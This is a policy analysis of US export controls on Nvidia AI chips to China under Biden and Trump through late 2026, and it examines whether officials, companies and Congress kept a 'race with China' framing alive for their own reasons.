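A chip performs more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Multiplying its speed by the length of the numbers in bits corrects for this. Nvidia's H20 performs 296 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 296 × 8 = 2,368. The other scores below are also calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

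| Nvidia chip | Score | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | Licence required since August 2022, at first through a notice to Nvidia |
| H20 | 2,368 | Designed to stay under the 2023 limits; licence required since April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | Case-by-case licences since January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Not allowed |

A chip above the threshold needs a licence, and BIS announces in advance how it will judge applications for each destination. A "presumption of denial" means BIS will refuse unless the exporter has an unusually good reason, while "case-by-case review" gives the exporter a real chance of approval. BIS can therefore open or close a market without changing the threshold, as it did with the H200.

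TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the US foreign direct product rule still applies to them. The rule covers goods from foreign factories with essential American equipment, which nearly every advanced chip factory has. Washington can therefore require a licence for a chip that a Taiwanese factory sells to a Chinese customer.

### Controls from 2019 to January 2025

Trump's first administration targeted individual companies. In May 2019 it put Huawei on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. In May and August 2020 it expanded the foreign direct product rule to cut Huawei off from chips made abroad, and in December 2020 it added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List.

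Biden extended chip controls from individual Chinese companies to the whole country. On 16 September 2022, his national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the United States had previously tried to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, BIS restricted sales to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on its measure of processing performance and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. It also restricted sales of chipmaking machines and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

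Nvidia responded by selling China the A800, essentially an A100 with a slower connection to other chips. On 17 October 2023, BIS dropped the connection-speed test and added limits on performance per square millimetre, so that buyers could not get around the rule by combining many small, powerful chips. One of the new limits started at a score of 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 to score just below that, at 2,368.

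The H20 had a lot of fast memory, which helps a model answer users quickly even if the chip's processing power is modest. In December 2024 BIS began to control this high-bandwidth memory when sold separately from chips, because Chinese chipmakers needed it for their own AI chips. The same package covered 24 more types of chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS released its "AI diffusion" rule, which let 18 close allies buy chips freely and set limits for most other countries, partly to stop chips from reaching China through them. The basic limit for a country such as India or Switzerland was 790 million points of processing performance through 2027, or about 50,000 Nvidia H100s at 15,832 points each. The H100 was Nvidia's best chip when BIS wrote the 2023 rule. Approved data center companies could exceed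 this limit.

The record up to this point fits the imitation explanation fairly well. Trump had used the Entity List and the foreign direct product rule against China, and Biden applied the same tools more widely. But Trump's first-term rules did not require a limit on chips for Switzerland, and Sullivan's speech had given a new reason for controls.

On 13 May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, two days before companies had to comply. Industry and allied governments had both protested the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the later rules by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The department still sought to control China, and on the same day it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export law.

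### The H20 and H200 decisions

Trump's first major decision about which chips China could buy concerned Nvidia's H20. On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the chip in China, which in practice stopped sales. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter. The requirement went further than Biden's controls, which had allowed H20 sales.

In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences after all. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chip was part of a trade deal over magnets, which American manufacturers needed from China. China had not become weaker in those three months, and Trump had not published a new account of the AI race. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these chip sales to China.

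Trump went much further on 8 December 2025, when he announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says his decision followed a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The US government would receive 25 percent, this time through a tariff on chips that came from Taiwan to the United States before going on to China. The chips may have been routed this way because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

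BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. Chips became eligible for case-by-case review if they scored below 21,000 and their memory speed was below a set limit. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Chinese buyers also had to screen their own customers and that an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. The rule also capped each company's sales to China relative to its American sales.

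The new limit gave China access to chips that were faster than before and much closer to the American frontier. When Nvidia designed the H20 for China in 2023, it had about 15 percent of the processing performance of the H100. The H200 has 44 percent of the performance of a B200. These figures don't strongly support one defence of the limit, which is that advances in technology had made selling an older chip a smaller concession.

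### Approved chips that did not arrive

On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the 2018 act to publish the licensing records. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter.

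That is still more than 17 times the basic limit that Biden's diffusion rule would have set for India. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that the approvals, which ran to 11 May 2026, included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. Together these make up almost a third of the total. The Pentagon has identified all four companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

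Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Beijing let ByteDance and Tencent take their first deliveries (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland.

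By then, the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. Divided among the estimated 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, that is $4,000 each, far below the price of an H200. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the estimate is too high. On 17 November, Colette Kress, who had just replaced Huang, said without giving a reason that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China.

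Shipments are therefore a poor measure of American policy in 2026. Trump approved hundreds of thousands of chips for sale to China, but deliveries were low because Beijing turned most of them away.

### The tightening before Shenzhen

On 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia, his administration restricted a different route to American chips. Chinese companies can rent computing power in foreign data centers without importing the chips themselves. Under the new rule, chip sellers need a licence if they know that a data center will provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

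Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of processing performance. Dividing by the H200's score shows how many chips that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

That is a small share of a modern AI data center, so the rule covers most serious AI training. Operators can't avoid it by splitting the work between linked buildings. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

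The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS saw a high risk of diversion, though it exempts many American companies operating there. All five countries had faced limits under Biden's diffusion rule. The November rule formally abolished most of the diffusion rule, including its control on AI models, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Eighteen months after dropping Biden's attempt to control chips in third countries, Trump's officials were working on much the same problem with a narrower rule.

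It is hard to know how much the race with China affected the timing. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against the company. Trump suggests in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) that Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. "I understand both sides of it," he said.

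The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it had not written. If Trump's suggestion about Lutnick is right, the Commerce Department, which runs the controls, had been protecting the truce with China while the Treasury, which one might expect to care more about trade, pushed for restrictions. Lasting agency interests don't easily explain why the two departments would take those positions.

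The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. The meeting left chip controls and other disputes unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, Bessent said that no further restrictions on older Nvidia chips were necessary.

### Denial and diffusion

American officials used the AI race with China to argue for two opposite policies. One policy, denial, is to keep chips from China so that the United States keeps its lead. The other, diffusion, is to sell American chips widely so that the rest of the world, perhaps even China, comes to depend on them. Despite its name, Biden's "AI diffusion" rule was closer to denial because it limited the spread of American chips.

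In 2022, Sullivan set out the official policy of denying advanced chips to China, and Mast became one of its main advocates under Trump. Mast starts from the view that AI chips are weapons. In a speech to The Ripon Society (2026), a Republican group, he said that Congress would normally have no business telling companies where to sell, but that chips were essential to "military dominance". When his committee approved a bill to track exported chips, he pointed to their use on the battlefields of Ukraine and in decisions about nuclear weapons, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

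He also makes an argument about scarcity. He told a hearing in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips are so good that China would probably overtake the United States if it could buy them freely. Nextgov reports that witnesses at the hearing doubted China was about to take the lead, but they too warned that more American chips could speed up its AI and military programmes. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit what Chinese factories can produce. If those factories already sell every AI chip they can make, an imported H200 adds to China's computing power without taking a customer from Huawei.

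After a classified briefing in April 2026, Mast and House Intelligence Committee chair Rick Crawford said in a statement that controls on chips and chipmaking machines had strengthened the American advantage (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They also accused China of getting around the controls through smuggling and remote access, and concluded that Congress should close the loopholes. A sceptic could use the same facts to argue that the controls don't fully deny China access to chips.

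Huang was the best-known advocate of diffusion. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He argued that Chinese researchers would carry on without Nvidia and build their work around Chinese chips.

Programmers who have built their work on Nvidia's CUDA software need time and money to move it to another company's chips. Customers are therefore slow to switch, and those who do leave are hard to win back. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, warned against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market, since the profits could help it compete elsewhere. Lutnick said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Under this approach, America would sell China chips slightly better than those China could make itself, while keeping the best ones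 at home.

Lutnick's plan is a lot like the policy Sullivan abandoned in 2022, when he decided that staying a couple of generations ahead was not enough. The rivalry framing doesn't determine which of them was right, because that depends on what winning means. Each H200 sold to Tencent is a loss if winning means having the most computing power, but a gain if it means supplying the world's AI developers.

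The disagreement depends on whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. In 2026, Beijing limited H200 imports although Chinese companies wanted more, which suggests that Chinese officials believe imports would take business from their own chipmakers. Sacks and Huang seem to have been right that imports threatened Huawei. But diffusion to China works only if Beijing lets its companies become dependent on American chips, and it had good reason not to. The shortage of computing power also supports Mast, because companies that short of chips would probably have used the H200s alongside Chinese ones.

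The case for diffusion is stronger outside China, where governments are less determined to avoid American suppliers. In its November 2026 statement, BIS combined diffusion with export controls, promising to promote American technology worldwide while keeping sensitive technology from those who threaten American security. That policy is coherent for Brazil or Malaysia, but it doesn't explain why American companies should sell to Alibaba.

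### Resistance in Congress

Congress began to resist chip sales soon after the H200 announcement, and Republicans led much of the effort. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reports that Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act on 19 December 2025 and modelled it on congressional review of arms sales. The bill would require the government to notify lawmakers before selling adversaries any chip at least as capable as the H20, and lawmakers would have 30 days to respond.

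In January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. Roll Call (2026) also reports a 47–0 vote for a study of China's AI capabilities. Sacks opposed the bill and, according to ArcaMax, endorsed an X post saying it would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China and blaming it on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff. Mast and 15 other Republicans had sponsored the bill. Both sides claimed to be the ones serious about beating China.

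The issue was probably more awkward for Republicans than the committee vote suggests. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reports that most avoided criticising Trump in public, while some complained about the sales in private. A bill about export procedure let them oppose the policy without attacking the president.

| Bill | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
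|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Let Congress review sales of advanced chips; a later version bans the best ones for a time | Due to join the annual defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Track exported chips to detect diversion | Due to join the defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on sales to Chinese chipmakers | Due to join the defence bill |
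| Mike Lawler's remote access bill | Extend export controls to rented computing power | Passed the House |
| SAFE Chips Act | Restrict sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries | Introduced in December 2025 |

Tom's Hardware describes the SAFE Chips Act and Mast's bill as part of the same reaction to chip sales to countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The administration's November 2026 rule put in place part of what Lawler, a New York Republican, had proposed as legislation.

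Democrats also opposed the sales. Congressman Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded the H200 licensing records under the same 2018 act that Mast later used to publish such records, according to Meeks's office. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that Senate Democrats pressed Trump to hold firm on export controls when he met Xi in September 2026. Opposition parties like to call a president weak on China, so the Democrats' opposition is weaker evidence of conviction than the Republican votes are.

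Congress passes a defence bill every year, which makes it a convenient way to pass measures that might fail alone. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved to add the three chip measures in July. Chinese officials objected, and so did some Americans. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026), a column by a former Republican congressman, argues that the measures should be left out because they would harm the American chip industry. Such opposition had succeeded in December 2025, when negotiators dropped a Senate measure that would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before Chinese ones.

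On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip measures proposed for the defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed to enter the bill, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). The resulting text would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months.

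Congress had not yet passed the bill, and its main ban was weaker than Mast's first draft suggested. The 18-month ban would cover Blackwell chips, which Trump already refused to sell to China, but not the H200, a chip one generation older whose sale had angered many members of Congress. Congress was close to writing Trump's limit into law, which would stop him from giving it up in a later deal.

### What the chip record shows

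Biden and Trump could both be seen as trying to win the AI rivalry, Biden by denying chips to China and Trump by spreading American technology. This explains Trump's withdrawal of Biden's diffusion rule quite well, since he wanted allies and other customers to buy American, but it explains the sales to China less well. If the government had allowed H200 sales to make China dependent, it would presumably have chosen the chips and the timing for that purpose. Instead, the decisions came after a summit, a trade deal and months of lobbying. The government also took a share of the money, which does nothing to make Chinese programmers prefer CUDA.

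Trade interests clearly mattered, and Lutnick said so in the H20 case, but they did not fully override the rivalry with China. Trump didn't allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China, although the company would have made a great deal of money from the sales. He also approved new restrictions as he was leaving to see Xi, though a president who cared only about the truce would probably have waited a week.

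The evidence best supports the conclusion that the rivalry framing does not constrain the president. The clearest case is the H20 chip, which Trump blocked in April 2025 and released in July. The rival, his advisers and the goal of American leadership were the same both times, so the framing can't explain the reversal. It may well help keep the most advanced chips off the market, since neither president proposed selling those to China freely, but it has supported almost any decision about less advanced ones.

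China's power could still explain why both administrations controlled chips, and why the problem of third countries came back after Trump dropped Biden's solution. Better explanations for the H20 and H200 sales are Trump's preferences, his dealings with Xi and Nvidia, and a 2018 law that leaves most of these choices to the executive.

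## What officials, companies, Congress and voters wanted

Trump blocked the H20 in April and released it in July under the same China-rivalry framing, so the framing can't have lasted because it determined presidents' decisions. It may have lasted because it was useful to people around both presidents. Officials had policies to defend, companies wanted contracts or lighter rules, and members of Congress had to face voters. If domestic structure explains the framing, these people should have wanted it both before and after January 2025, whichever party held the White House.

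Officials, companies, Congress and voters nearly always talked about China and AI while defending a record or asking for something, so statements they made against their own interests deserve more weight.

### Biden's officials

Three days before he left office, Jake Sullivan called two reporters to warn the country about AI. Most of the quoted words in the resulting article, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), are about danger. Sullivan denied being an "AI doomer" but said that failure could be "dramatic, and dramatically negative", and listed the spread of lethal weapons, job losses and misinformation. He also said that private companies now had so much capability that government would need a new kind of relationship with them.

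The article's most quoted line comes from the reporters rather than Sullivan. They wrote that "every background conversation we had with President Biden's high command came back to China". They added that officials had also talked about ethics, misinformation and jobs, but "Nothing else matters, they basically said." "Basically" indicates that this is a paraphrase of several unnamed people. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* later repeated the line without that word, which makes it read almost like a quotation.

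The account is still useful, because officials who speak anonymously have less reason to tailor what they say to the public. But no one can check who said what. These officials were also about to hand their work to a Republican, and competition with China was the part he was most likely to keep.

People who made Biden's China policy described a less combative approach in interviews with the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They believed that neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic consequences, and their aim was "not dominance, but competitive coexistence". Both accounts could be true, since an official can accept that China will remain a great power and still badly want to stay ahead of it in AI. Carnegie adds that this approach has lasted into Trump's second term. Trump's dealings with Xi fit that claim better than his administration's AI plan, which opens with "global dominance".

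Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave the fullest account on the record. He spoke on 9 December 2024 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, with 42 days left in the job. The host, Gregory Allen, told him that an earlier panelist thought Biden's 2023 order and 2024 memorandum might have come from two different administrations (CSIS, *International AI Policy*, 2024). Buchanan replied that the same people had written both. He saw testing models as a way of staying ahead, saying that "you can go faster when you go safer". He said early railroads had many accidents until companies and government agreed on safety standards, after which the trains also ran faster.

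Buchanan also explained the origin of the October 2022 chip controls. A small group, including him, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, had concluded that computing power would matter enormously for AI and that the United States and its partners controlled the supply. They took the argument to Sullivan and Biden before ChatGPT existed. A year later, in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he recalled that when he arrived at the White House in 2021, he thought his beliefs about AI and computing power were sound but couldn't prove them. He had already published on the subject as a professor.

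The most important policy of the rivalry seems to have begun with a few appointees who already had the idea when they joined the administration. This weakens a structural explanation, because a different group might have advised Biden differently. But the group's main evidence was that China's military was using American chips, and any administration could have seen that. Trump's earlier measures against Huawei also suggest that some kind of control was likely in any case.

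Even the published rules are limited evidence of officials' motives. Allen pointed out that an export rule has to include the reasons the law requires, but officials may have had others. He asked whether officials in 2022 were already thinking about the most advanced AI models. Buchanan said he had long believed these models were important but would not speak for his colleagues.

He predicted "far more continuity than not continuity" under Trump, with disagreement mainly over how domestic agencies should handle AI. His forecast was fairly accurate, but he also wanted the new administration to keep his policies, which gave him a reason to call them nonpartisan.

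Sullivan made a similar forecast about technology restrictions and got it partly wrong. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), he says he expected Trump to keep the restrictions and was surprised when they were loosened. Sullivan had started in 2021 from the premise that China was determined to surpass the United States, and he presumably thought his successors would see the same threat and respond in much the same way. The Trump administration did see the threat, but it still allowed sales of the H200 chip to China.

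### The drafting of Trump's plan

Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, endorsed Trump's Action Plan, according to the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*. The plan treated Biden's main AI order as a step towards onerous regulation, and Sullivan had little to gain from praising it, so his endorsement is better evidence that the two teams really agreed than most of what either said about itself.

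Dean Ball, who wrote most of the plan, was a think tank researcher with a newsletter on AI. Soon after the 2024 election, he published a list of proposals for the new government, which helped him get a job at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. He stayed four months. A Kamala Harris White House might not have hired him, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that he would have proposed basically the same list if she had won, with less hope of seeing it adopted.

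Ball doesn't "love the title" of the plan, "Winning the Race". In *The Bitter Lessons*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he calls "race" an "especially inapt metaphor" because nobody knows where the finish line is. He thinks "unbounded, multi-dimensional, technological, scientific, and economic competition" would be more accurate, though too long for the cover. But the same essay ends by describing the United States and China as "locked into a structural conflict".

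That phrase mostly shows that an official believed in a structural explanation, and is only weak evidence that the explanation is correct. If enough officials believe that conflict with China is unavoidable, their belief could keep the framing going even if they are wrong.

In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, Ball explains that his office got the task of writing the plan within days of Trump's executive order, and that he "held the pen" for most of the process. By late April the draft was about three-quarters of the way to its final form. He sent each agency only the parts it would have to carry out. White House offices saw the whole text about a month before publication, but agencies saw it at the last minute and had to approve only their own sections.

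The permanent departments therefore had little chance to shape the introduction, where the plan makes its claim about a race for dominance. For this document at least, that counts against the idea that the bureaucracy carried the framing from one president to the next. There was some continuity within the White House, however, because Ball's superior, Michael Kratsios, had also served in Trump's first administration, as John Hamre recalled when introducing him in CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025). His return fits the imitation explanation.

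Ball also says in a podcast interview (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball (2025), in *Scaling Laws*) that staff have to keep to messages agreed by the senior White House team, and that they represent the president, not themselves. What he said after leaving is therefore better evidence of his views than the plan is. In 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI, which gives him a new interest that could influence what he says.

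In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, Ball says he wrote the plan both for the Washington of 2025 and for the same people a little later, when they would take very advanced AI more seriously and might read the text differently. The race language may have been meant for the 2025 readers and the passages on evaluation and control for the later ones, though Ball doesn't say so.

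### What companies asked for in the name of China

Before Ball wrote the plan, the White House asked the public what should be in it and received just over 10,000 comments by mid-March 2025. According to Just Security, they came from AI companies, news publishers, business groups and think tanks, among others. Ball found many of them helpful and a few extremely helpful.

OpenAI and Anthropic both used Trump's language in their submissions, but they wanted quite different things (Lehane, 2025; Anthropic, 2025). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, put the sentence about American dominance from Executive Order 14179 at the top of his letter. Anthropic offered to help strengthen "America's dominance" and credited Trump's first term with starting the chip restrictions that Biden had greatly expanded.

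| Company | Request | How China came into it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Protection from state AI laws | States can enforce their laws more easily on American firms than on Chinese ones |
| OpenAI | Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | Chinese developers probably have the same data and will ignore the owners' rights |
| OpenAI | Faster use of AI in government | China has ambitious targets for AI in its own administration |
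| Anthropic | Controls on Nvidia's H20 chip | Nvidia made it for China, and it can train and run powerful models |
| Anthropic | Government tests of powerful models | China is building such models too, and DeepSeek's R1 answered most questions about biological weapons |

OpenAI used competition with China to argue for fewer rules, while Anthropic used it to argue for more testing and tighter export controls. Anthropic wrote that developers like itself should have to test their models if evidence showed critical risks to national security. China's behaviour alone cannot explain both companies' requests. Each probably already knew what it wanted and chose the argument that this White House would take most seriously. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, described the method to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

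Anthropic cited China for only some of its proposals. It asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027, arguing partly that American developers might otherwise move to authoritarian countries with cheap energy, but the news reports it cited there were about the Middle East. OpenAI cited China more consistently. Transformer counts over 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission, with at least one in every proposal.

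Some of these requests came before the China argument used to support them. In December 2024, Buchanan said companies kept telling the government they did not want 50 different standards in the United States. He presented this as a matter of speed and convenience. Three months later, Lehane told the White House that the 781 AI bills then before the states could undermine American leadership and benefit China.

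The companies had sounded different in 2023. That May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should consider licensing the most powerful models. He also asked senators not to hold back small companies, researchers or open-source developers, and said AI might one day help cure cancer. IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted "precision regulation", meaning rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. By 2025, OpenAI was asking for a voluntary partnership with the government and protection from liability under state laws.

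Part of this change comes from the question, since the hearing was about oversight of AI and the consultation was about American dominance. The argument about China was also not new. Transformer notes that Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition could leave America behind Chinese competitors. It also cites a New Yorker report that Altman told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a state programme to build human-level AI. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch.

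#### Whether the companies persuaded anyone

OpenAI suggested "reimagining" the AI Safety Institute as a single "front door" for companies that would also check foreign models for back doors and "malign influence". In June 2025, Lutnick gave the renamed institute, CAISI, nearly the same duties. Anthropic had asked Trump to preserve the institute, and this mostly did so. Within five weeks of Anthropic's request, the administration also restricted exports of H20 chips, as the company wanted, but it reversed that decision in July.

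Other requests failed. OpenAI wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in Biden's diffusion rule, with more countries in the top tier and no limits on how many chips they could buy. Anthropic wanted to close what it saw as a loophole for smugglers in the same rule. Two months later, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's submission. That may be true, but a company gains by appearing influential. Lobbyists also often ask for what officials already have in mind, so a policy that matches an earlier request wasn't necessarily influenced by it.

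The word "rails" is a small example of the same difficulty, because an investor who disliked Biden's AI policy, Biden's adviser and OpenAI all adopted it within months. Sullivan told Axios that the investor, Marc Andreessen, had urged him to consider why the world would be better off with AI running "on American rails", which Sullivan called "a very fair point". Lehane used "American rails" in his submission in March 2025. In June, in another of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) columns, an unnamed OpenAI official praised Trump's team for making sure the world would build on "U.S.-led AI rails".

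Sullivan named Andreessen as the person who made the argument to him, which is unusual. But in the same week that Axios published the interview, the Biden administration issued its diffusion rule, which limited access to chips for most of the world. Sullivan had accepted Andreessen's point but kept the policy that Andreessen wanted to change.

Transformer makes the strongest case that industry sustains the framing. It argues that Biden's White House listened to one group of companies and foundations, and that Trump's listens to another. The first group included former Google chief Eric Schmidt, the research centres CSET and RAND, and Anthropic, and wanted to deny chips to China. The second includes the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the circle around investor Peter Thiel, and is closer to the position of Nvidia, which wants to sell chips to China. Both groups describe a race with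 China. This would neatly explain why the framing stayed the same while chip policy changed.

Much of the evidence, however, consists of jobs, grants and friendships. These ties show who could have influenced whom, but companies would also have talked about China if officials had believed in the race first. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also paid for work at CSET and RAND. The funder is unlikely to have chosen the article's account of the Biden years, so that half of the article is somewhat more credible.

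Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) offers better evidence that companies invoke China selectively. It reports that the leading AI companies were warming to state safety laws because the laws had begun to resemble one another. Lehane had warned a year earlier that such laws might weaken national security, but he now called the trend "reverse federalism". Similar rules are cheaper to follow, which explains his change of tone better than anything China did.

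A harder line on China can benefit American AI developers while raising costs for the businesses that use AI. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that, after the release of Kimi K3, officials were considering a ban on advanced Chinese models. Many American businesses use Chinese models because they are cheaper, and a ban could leave those businesses dependent on OpenAI and Anthropic.

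### Congress

Congress is a good place to look for domestic structure, since most members keep their seats when the president changes. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied how senators and witnesses talked about AI in six oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, before Trump's return. The hearings included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, labelled passages of one to six lines by the ideas in them, and grouped the ideas into broad themes.

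Three beliefs recurred at the hearings: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building a technology that promotes the country's values and interests. Leach calls the third belief "AI nationalism". She argues that industry witnesses introduced all three and senators then repeated them with fewer qualifications. For example, Altman told the first hearing that current systems could not yet cure cancer or solve climate change. At the second, the subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses".

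That order of events is suggestive, but senators also read newspapers and meet lobbyists outside hearings. Leach illustrates her themes with quotations but doesn't count how often each theme appeared, so her study can't show whether talk of China grew over the two years. It also covers only one subcommittee, under a Democratic majority. She describes industry representatives as ten of sixteen participants but gives the total number of witnesses as 21. Ten of 21 would be a little under half, still a large share for hearings about regulating that industry.

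Her quotations are less about China than the label "AI nationalism" suggests. Most of those under that label are about innovation or the American way of making rules. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, spoke of "preserving the U.S. lead" without saying over whom. Only two of the speakers she quotes name China. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, said that Beijing wanted AI to reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and asked how America could promote AI that strengthened democracy. Rijul Gupta, who runs a company that detects fake media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation.

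Gupta and OpenAI's Lehane both concluded that the United States should regulate lightly, but their warnings about China were almost opposite. Gupta presented China as a country with too much regulation, while Lehane, in 2025, presented it as a place where companies could escape the rules that bound Americans.

Blumenthal reached a similar conclusion about slowing down, but his argument did not depend on China. He told the second hearing that a pause in AI development would not happen because companies were in a "gold rush". This suggests that senators in 2023 thought of AI as a race partly because they saw companies racing one another.

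Rivalry with China already played a larger part in the debate over chips. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) recounts that both parties in Congress cheered Biden's controls and that Republicans wanted more. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, took DeepSeek's success in January 2025 as a warning that America could fall behind. In May, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, both spoke of a race with China. Cruz concluded that America should avoid European-style regulation, but Democrats could speak of a race without agreeing with him on that.

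A year later, Coons argued against letting China have Nvidia's most advanced chips. He had been worried about Chinese AI since at least 2023, under a president of his own party, so his position in 2026 was not simply a way to attack Trump. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, wrote to the administration about a "dual mandate" to win the race while dealing with serious security challenges.

Congress is the best evidence for the domestic structure explanation. Its members pressed for a tough line on China under both Biden and Trump, even when Republicans had to vote against Trump's wishes on chip sales. But their agreement may be a response to China's rise. In that case, outside pressure would be working through domestic structure, and the external and domestic explanations would be parts of one explanation.

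### Voters

Politicians might use the rivalry framing because voters want them to, but a poll that asks only about the pace of AI could not show this. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want America to stay ahead of China if development continues. The wording could also change the answer a good deal, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment on disease programmes, because mentioning a Chinese lead gives people a reason to accept speed and mentioning accidents gives them a reason to refuse it. A fairer test would ask half the sample about speed alone and the other half the same question after a sentence about China, then compare the results.

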